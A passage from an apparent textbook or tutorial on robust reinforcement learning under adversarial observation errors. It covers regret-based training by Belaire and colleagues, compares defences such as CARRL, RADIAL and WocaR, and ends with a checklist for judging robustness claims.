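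Constant errors also limit the benefit of combining readings. If a camera always overestimates a motionless pedestrian's distance by the same amount, every reading gives the same range of possible distances, so later readings rule out nothing new. An attacker can exploit this by repeating the same false observation.

Combining readings also lowers coverage, because every reading's set has to contain the true state. A single set that misses the true state can exclude it permanently, so the designer should choose a radius that gives the desired coverage over the whole episode.

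When no state fits all the observations, the radius or the model of motion must be wrong, so the program should record the event. The agent of Venkatesh and colleagues would then trust its latest observation completely, although no such event occurred in the runs they logged. For a robot near people, it would be safer to slow down and start again with the full set around the latest observation.

### Minimising regret instead of guarding the worst case

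The worst-case rule considers only the lowest value of each action, however unlikely it is. If an agent is instead trained to keep its actions the same, the few attacks that succeed can do great damage. In a small highway example by Belaire and colleagues, only 5 percent of attempted attacks changed the action of RADIAL, an agent trained this way, but its score fell from about 22 to 4. One of their own agents changed its action in 60 percent of attempts and still scored 20.

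Their agents minimise regret, defined here as a policy's value without an attack minus its value under attack. The regret in CARRL's certificate instead compares the chosen action with the best one.

Calculating this regret for every possible attacker is impractical. Belaire and colleagues therefore add up, step by step, how much lower the immediate reward could be if the true state were a neighbour of the observed one:

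δ(z, a) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ E[min over a′ of δ(z′, a′)].

Here z is the observed state, N(z) the set of states around it and z′ the next state. The agent learns δ in much the same way as Q-values, but takes the action with the lowest δ. A car trained like this keeps enough distance from others that a small error in their positions makes little difference.

Low regret does not guarantee a good return. In the corridor, the detour is worth 7 wherever the pedestrian is, so its regret is zero. When the gap is very wide, driving straight also has no regret, and the agent cannot tell that it is worth 3 more. For their Q-learning agent, Belaire and colleagues therefore combine the two aims by maximising

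value − β × δ,

where β sets how cautious the agent is. If δ were the exact loss under the worst attacker, this would equal (1 − β) times the value without an attack plus β times the value under attack. At β = 0 the agent ignores attacks, and at β = 1 it considers only the worst case. When the gap looks safe but the set includes a collision, driving straight is worth 10 − 60β, so the robot drives on if β is below 0.05. The designer can choose β with a sweep, just like a radius.

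The highway results include the Q-learning agent and one based on PPO:

| Agent | No attack | Trained attacker | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 24.9 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| CARRL | 24.4 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Regret, Q-learning | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
| Regret, PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

Regret training greatly reduced the damage from attacks, but it sometimes lowered performance when there was no attack. On HalfCheetah, PPO with regret training scored 4,426 without an attack, compared with 5,566 for ordinary PPO. Under attack, it scored 4,240, compared with 1,483 for ordinary PPO.

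The approximation predicts the next state as if the observation were true, so it leaves out the possibility that a wrong action takes the agent somewhere else. Training also requires the rewards of neighbouring states, which a simulator can supply but a real robot cannot measure. If rewards are rare or similar, δ gives the agent little to learn from. Belaire and colleagues suggest that this is why their Q-learning agent's score in Pong fell from 21 to 14 under attack, while the PPO version still scored 20.

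In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) replace the lowest neighbouring reward with an average over the possible true states, weighted by the agent's belief in each. They report better results than earlier defences on simulated robots, Atari games and driving tasks. The belief, however, depends on an assumption about how the attacker chooses observations.

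They also prove that their measure differs from the actual loss by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ is an upper limit on how much the attack can change the probabilities of what the agent observes next. At γ = 0.99 and Ξ = 0.01, this bound is already 0.99K, so the theorem guarantees little unless the attack hardly changes these probabilities.

### Checking a robustness claim

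A claim that an agent is "robust to errors of 0.1" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. These questions help to fill in the rest:

1. What are the units? The reader should be able to convert the radius to metres, degrees or steps of brightness for every input. For normalised inputs, this requires the standard deviations.
2. Which norm does the claim use? With 17 inputs, an L∞ radius of 0.05 allows errors with an L2 norm of up to 0.21. A guarantee for an L2 radius of 0.05 does not cover them.
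3. Where is the centre? A deployed agent cannot centre its set on the true state, as a test with PD-NUUS does.
4. Does the limit apply to each step or to the whole episode? Li and colleagues, in their guarantees for risk-averse agents, limit the combined error over an episode. An L2 budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps allows an error of only 0.014 per step.
5. What is the coverage? It may apply to one input, to all inputs at one step or to a whole episode, and only under the policy and conditions of the calibration runs.
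6. How strong was the attacker? Chen and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO on Hopper with an L∞ radius of 0.20. Three attackers reduced its discounted return of 268 by at most 10 points, but a fourth reduced it by 152. The attacker should also know which defence the agent uses.
7. Do the measured errors fit inside the tolerated set? Checking each input separately is not enough. A corridor robot that drives straight on at measured gaps of 1.1 metres or more can tolerate an error of 0.6 metres in distance or 0.3 metres per second in speed, but not both at once. A sensor with errors of up to 0.4 metres and 0.2 metres per second is within both limits, yet it can overestimate the gap by 0.8 metres and cause a collision.
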